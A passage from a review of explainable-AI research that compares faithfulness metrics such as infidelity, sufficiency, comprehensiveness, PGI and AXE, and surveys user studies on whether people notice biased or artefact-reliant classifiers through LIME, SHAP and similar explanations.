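Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model outputs 20 when four features are present, and removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations, using the top two features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

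| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. Exact Shapley values for this model rank the first feature highest, but the explanation with the best sufficiency and the one with the best comprehensiveness both leave it out of their top two features.

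Shanklin and colleagues don't regard such conflicts as measurement errors. A list of top features can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, so the right measure depends on what the explanation is for. Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. These notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination, and they fail to do so if a lender can cite a harmless reason when a protected characteristic decided the outcome.

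This convincingly explains disagreements about complicated models, but it doesn't justify all of them. When a model uses race alone, the prediction depends on race and race is enough to produce it, so a measure that scores another feature higher is wrong whichever of the two it tests.

Faithfulness measures often disagree in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) found little agreement in how three measures ranked explanations from Kernel SHAP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients on tabular data. Changing the type of noise or the number of top features could also change the ranking under PGI. On one dataset, PGI ranked random explanations above those from a version of integrated gradients. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, reports no correlation between infidelity and the other faithfulness measures. New methods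 still rely on such scores. *CID* (2025), for example, uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare its own method with SHAP and LIME.

### AXE: predicting the model's output from the top features

Rawal and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither altered inputs nor a known answer. It follows three principles:

- *Local contextualisation*: the preferred explanation can change from one input to another.
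- *Model relativism*: it can also change from one model to another.
- *On-manifold evaluation*: the score depends only on what the model does with realistic inputs.

Their measure, AXE, checks how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output. If the explanation ranks race first, AXE finds the people in the dataset who are closest to the defendant on race, ignoring every other column. It then uses the model's outputs for those people to predict its output for the defendant. The score for a dataset is the proportion of correct predictions.

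Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten classifiers that decide real cases by one protected feature but were designed to mislead LIME or SHAP. They wrote the competing explanations by hand. For all ten classifiers, AXE scored the explanation naming the protected feature above those naming a decoy. PGI did so for seven. PGU, which adds noise to unimportant features and gives a better score when the prediction changes little, did so for three.

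The protected feature's AXE score was always at least 0.95. But features that the classifiers did not use on real cases scored between 0.53 and 0.79, so a score of 0.75 on an ordinary model could belong to a feature that the model does not use.

Correlated columns cause more trouble for AXE. If the model uses only race and postcode matches race for 90% of people, an explanation that names postcode gets an AXE score of about 0.9. If postcode matches race for everyone, that explanation scores 1, the same as the correct one. SHAP's conditional average has the same weakness.

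In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) recommend AXE for choosing between models that make similar predictions in different ways. AXE can help only where those predictions differ. If two models give the same outputs on the whole dataset, any given explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if one model uses race and the other postcode. The claim that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes is therefore too strong.

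### The case against an ideal answer

Rawal and colleagues also object to scoring explanations against an ideal ground truth. Using a linear model's weights as the answer for every input favours one explanation for everybody, and using the same region of an image every time ignores differences between models. They add that common agreement scores are crude, because an explanation that correctly ranks one feature above another gets the same rank-agreement score whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.98 or 0.99 and 0.01.

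Most of these objections to planted-feature tests have an answer. The ground truth in such a test comes from the model, so highlighting a hospital tag can be correct for one classifier and a false alarm for another. It can also vary with the input, since Sippy and colleagues' stained words matter only in the reviews that contain them. The scoring is crude when it uses ranks alone, but Lee and colleagues avoid this by using squared errors. The evidence for AXE is itself a planted-feature test, since it comes from ten classifiers that each depend on one known feature.

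The objection does hold against image benchmarks that never test what the model uses. And AXE is meant for models already in use, for which nobody can look up the right answer.

### Intervening inside a language model

Researchers can also intervene on one feature at a time and compare the measured effects with the attributions. Wang and colleagues did this by swapping identity words in hate-speech data. Xie and Al-Moubayed did it inside GPT-2 Small, using features they had extracted from one of its layers. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from these features, and used SHAP to explain the probes. They then strengthened each of 116 features in the language model itself and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

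For a linear probe, the size of a feature's average SHAP score had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the feature's effect. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.279. The correlations for the direction of the effect were −0.05 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies the features that matter.

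SHAP explained the probes, while the effects came from the language model, so the low correlations are not good evidence that SHAP is inaccurate. The SHAP scores are exact for the linear probe, so the gap must come from differences between the probe and the language model, or from how the experiment averaged the scores and measured the effects.

The averaging alone could explain the result for direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

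$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ the feature's mean in 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets of sentences come from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly chance, and so is its sign. The weights themselves don't have this problem, and their correlation with direction was 0.41. In a separate test on individual sentences, where Xie and Al-Moubayed switched active features off, SHAP's correlation with direction was positive but small, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

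### Testing the measures on known answers

Experimenters can use planted features to calibrate every measure described here. They score a correct explanation and several wrong ones, then check whether the correct one scores best. Several teams have run such tests, though not always with a planted feature.

Zhang and colleagues used their hand-written network that counts coloured pixels to rank attribution methods by how well each found the relevant pixels. They compared this ranking with the rankings from three other measures. Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, and insertion adds them in that order. Sensitivity-N checks whether the total attribution of random groups of pixels matches the change in output when those pixels are removed. A correlation of 1 with the network-based ranking would mean that a measure ranked the methods correctly.

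| Measure | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts erratically to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

In the second column, which is probably closer to a trained network, insertion was no better than an arbitrary ranking. The choice of replacement pixels may also matter. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) cites earlier evidence that deletion and insertion scores depend on such settings.

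Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calibrated four measures of faithfulness using decision trees' own explanations. Two of the measures have a perfect score of 1. They gave the explanations 0.79 and 0.78 on images with a black background, but 0.30 and 0.49 on images with textured backgrounds. Average infidelity, which should have been 0, rose from 6 to more than 80 million. The fourth measure, based on how much the output drops when regions of the image are altered, gave scores of about 0.2 on both kinds of background.

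They conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because their "perfect" explanation depends on how they chose to assign credit. It credits each pixel on the tree's decision path according to impurity, a quantity from the tree's training that needn't match the pixel's effect on one prediction. Altering the right regions also needn't lower the output by exactly 1. The collapse on textured backgrounds is more worrying, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar inputs distort these measures.

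Barr and colleagues tested measures of faithfulness without needing a perfect score for comparison. They took correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled them so that a growing share of people had someone else's explanation. A good measure should give steadily worse scores as that share grows. A measure that altered features in order of importance and tracked the model's performance did so, but PGI did not.

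A planted rule that uses only race would be too easy a test for calibrating faithfulness measures, since comprehensiveness, sufficiency and ROAR all handle it correctly. A useful calibration would also include a rule triggered by either of two features, a rule that requires both, and an unused copy of the planted feature. The copy matters most in a bias audit, because AXE and ROAR cannot distinguish it from the feature the model uses.

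## Whether people notice the planted feature

A correct ranking helps only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in the LIME paper with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and chose the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

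The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each mentioned snow or the background.

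| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise in students who mentioned snow is very unlikely to be luck. If students had been equally likely to change their answers in either direction, the probability of such a lopsided change would be at most about 0.002. For trust, the probability is between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on how many students switched each way, so that result is less certain. At least one student mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier, because three trusted it and only two didn't mention snow.

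The bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. The same students answered the same questions about the photographs twice, and some might have spotted the snow on a second look without LIME's help. The photographs also made the rule fairly easy to guess, since the presence or absence of snow matched all ten predictions, including the two mistakes. Snow is easy to see and name, and these students already knew that classifiers can pick up accidental patterns.

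Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without that training. They showed crowd workers explanations from their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, side by side with explanations from a second classifier trained without many of the misleading words, and asked which would do better in the real world. The original scored higher on the usual test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Each version of the experiment had 100 workers. Most correctly chose the second classifier, and LIME's explanations helped more than those from greedy word removal. This is encouraging, but comparing two classifiers is easier than judging one, because the sensible words in one list make the odd words in the other stand out.

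### Judging a classifier with and without a warning

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps from one of three gradient-based methods, not LIME or SHAP. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

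| Attribution method | Normal classifier (median) | Classifier that relies on the background (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants said that the background-reliant classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected other faulty classifiers, such as one trained on wrong labels, much more firmly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants judged mainly by the predictions. That strategy does not catch a classifier that relies on an artefact but still names the right breed. They add that people may depend less on predictions in tasks where they can't recognise the right answer themselves.

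Integrated gradients came closest to the ideal map in the same paper's computed comparison, but its median rating here was the same for both classifiers. This suggests that a good similarity score is poor evidence that a map will help people, although the two results don't strictly conflict because the computed comparison used birds and dogs rather than dog breeds.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a group that saw no explanations, and told only some of its 200 participants that the classifier might rely on artefacts. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The study tested SmoothGrad, concept activation and influence functions, but not LIME or SHAP. Concept activation and influence functions do not attribute a prediction to the input's features. *Concept activation* measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as a hospital tag, that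 the user defines with example images. *Influence functions* rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a given image.

The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Artefact-reliant, no warning | Artefact-reliant, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
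| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation method led people to reject the artefact-reliant classifier unless they were warned, and even then only concept activation did. The warning alone did not help, as people who received it without explanations gave the artefact-reliant classifier a higher median rating than the normal one.

The results are slightly better for SmoothGrad than Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Its median was one point lower for the artefact-reliant classifier than for the normal one, with or without a warning. Influence functions also had a median of 3 for the artefact-reliant classifier, but they had the same median for the normal one, so they seem to have made people doubtful in general. Concept activation has a built-in advantage once people know about an artefact, because someone must choose the artefact as a concept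 and collect images of it before the method can test for it.

### Data scientists who explain the fault away

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested SHAP on data scientists, the people most likely to use it. They gave 11 of them a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can be read directly.

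The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age to 38 for 10% of people with high incomes, which made the predictions jump at that age. They also split one kind of employer into three differently named categories, included education twice in different forms, and cut working hours into arbitrary ranges. They then asked participants about each of these features and gave them credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

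| Fault | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One employer under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges of working hours | 3 of 11 |

That is 11 successes out of a possible 44. Participants still rated how confident they were that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the jump at 38, the fault the chart had revealed, but treated the chart as a reason to accept it, remarking, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

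Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few people in any group voiced suspicions. The altered charts made no significant difference to whether participants thought the model was ready for use. Overall, about two thirds leaned towards using it.

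SHAP users read the charts less accurately than users of the additive model, and were less sceptical of the model when the charts were false. Two people who saw the genuine SHAP charts reached different views about bias. One was satisfied that ethnicity and gender had little effect, while the other worried that marital status ranked first. Both may have read the chart correctly, because small scores for ethnicity and gender don't rule out bias through other features.

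### A protected feature in plain sight

Without attributions, people can miss even a crude discriminatory rule. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) wrote a model that predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions, but no feature-importance scores. Nobody fully identified the rule, and only three people partly understood which features mattered most.

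Adding accurate but unhelpful details made matters worse. A group that also saw the model's accuracy, charts comparing the candidate with others, and profiles of similar candidates agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. The model's accuracy was 93.7%, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. Correll and colleagues did not test whether attributions would have exposed the rule, but their result suggests that auditors should be wary of dashboards that surround an attribution with reassuring statistics.

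Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, did show people how much the protected feature mattered. Their model recommended loans using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and approved 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. Across their experiments, 818 people, most without expertise in machine learning, judged seven loan scenarios. In one scenario, a man and a woman who matched on every other feature received different recommendations.

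The table gives average total scores for six kinds of chart. A higher number means better understanding, more perceived bias or more trust.

| Chart | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall (stacked arrows) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force (one divided bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (table of scores) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
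| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The researchers used SHAP's values and ranking for every chart, so the LIME row shows how well people read a LIME-style chart, not how well LIME finds a bias. The two SHAP charts contain the same numbers and differ only in design, yet their scores for perceived bias are 2.4 points apart, more than half the range of the column.

Ceteris-paribus profiles plot how a model's output would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. Varying only sex in this way would expose direct discrimination, but people who saw these profiles perceived the least bias. They had to work out the size of each effect from several graphs. When Kaufman and colleagues added explicit scores, understanding improved markedly and perceived bias rose a little.

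The most useful test of whether people detect bias compares this model with a fairer one shown in the same chart design. People perceived more bias in the unfair model, but the difference was only about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the unfair model would report more bias than a randomly chosen viewer of the fairer one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some people called the fairer model discriminatory just because sex and age were among its inputs. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the word "sex" may itself have prompted suspicion. If so, some of the people who correctly reported bias in the unfair model were reacting to the word rather than to how the model used it.

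### A protected feature behind a proxy

The result changes when the protected feature is not on the list. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, added invented genders to real loan records so that women appeared more likely to repay late. One version of their model used gender, and the other used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Each of the 350 participants saw one version and predicted whether ten applicants would repay on time, with or without an explanation.

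The explanations came from the weights of a logistic regression, not from LIME or SHAP. Each numeric feature's score was its weight multiplied by its value, which is close to what SHAP computes for a linear model. The explanations were therefore faithful to the model, so any failure to notice the bias came from the reader.

Explanations made people more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but had no significant effect when it used university. Some participants took the negative score as information about the college itself, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college."

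Explanations also made decisions less equal in both versions, because participants accepted fewer women. In the gender version, participants noticed the bias more but also followed it more. Their accuracy rose only because the researchers had built the link between gender and late repayment into the data.

Goyal and colleagues then told all the participants that the model accepted women much less often than men, and told some of the university group which colleges were mainly for women. These disclosures helped people who saw explanations of the university model recognize unfairness and treat women better. But they mostly just undid the harm from the explanations, since these people's decisions were no fairer than those of people who had received neither explanations nor disclosures.

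### Why the studies differ

None of these studies compared people's judgements with and without LIME or SHAP explanations for both a biased and an unbiased model. They also measured success differently. Ribeiro and colleagues counted any mention of snow, while Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people would recommend the classifier, so people had to judge the artefact serious enough to reject the classifier.

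Naming the feature in advance helps most when people also learn why it matters. Kaur and colleagues asked directly about age, and most participants still accepted the jump at 38. Goyal and colleagues' participants could see the university's score from the start, but they also needed to know which colleges admitted mainly women. A general warning that artefacts might exist helps much less than such specific information would, which may be why it helped participants so little with SmoothGrad in the 2022 study.

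Whether people notice a planted feature also depends on what they know. Snow behind a wolf is plainly irrelevant to the species, and most people know that lenders shouldn't use sex. A women's college is just as easy to see on a chart, but it looks like an ordinary fact about an applicant's education. So people noticing snow is weak evidence that they would notice a postcode that stands in for race.

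People also need to see inputs that contain the artefact, with explanations for the class associated with it, as Adebayo and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper. Five of the ten photographs in the husky experiment had snow. If 2% of X-rays had a hospital tag, a random sample of 20 would contain no tagged X-rays about two times in three. This is less of a problem with tabular data, because every applicant has an entry for sex, but Kaufman and colleagues still had to search their data for the matched man and woman.

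Selecting inputs to cover many important features helped real people as well as Ribeiro and colleagues' simulated users. Crowd workers were much better at choosing between the two text classifiers when they saw documents selected this way rather than at random. However, the method can only choose from the inputs it receives, and it relies on LIME giving the artefact a high score.
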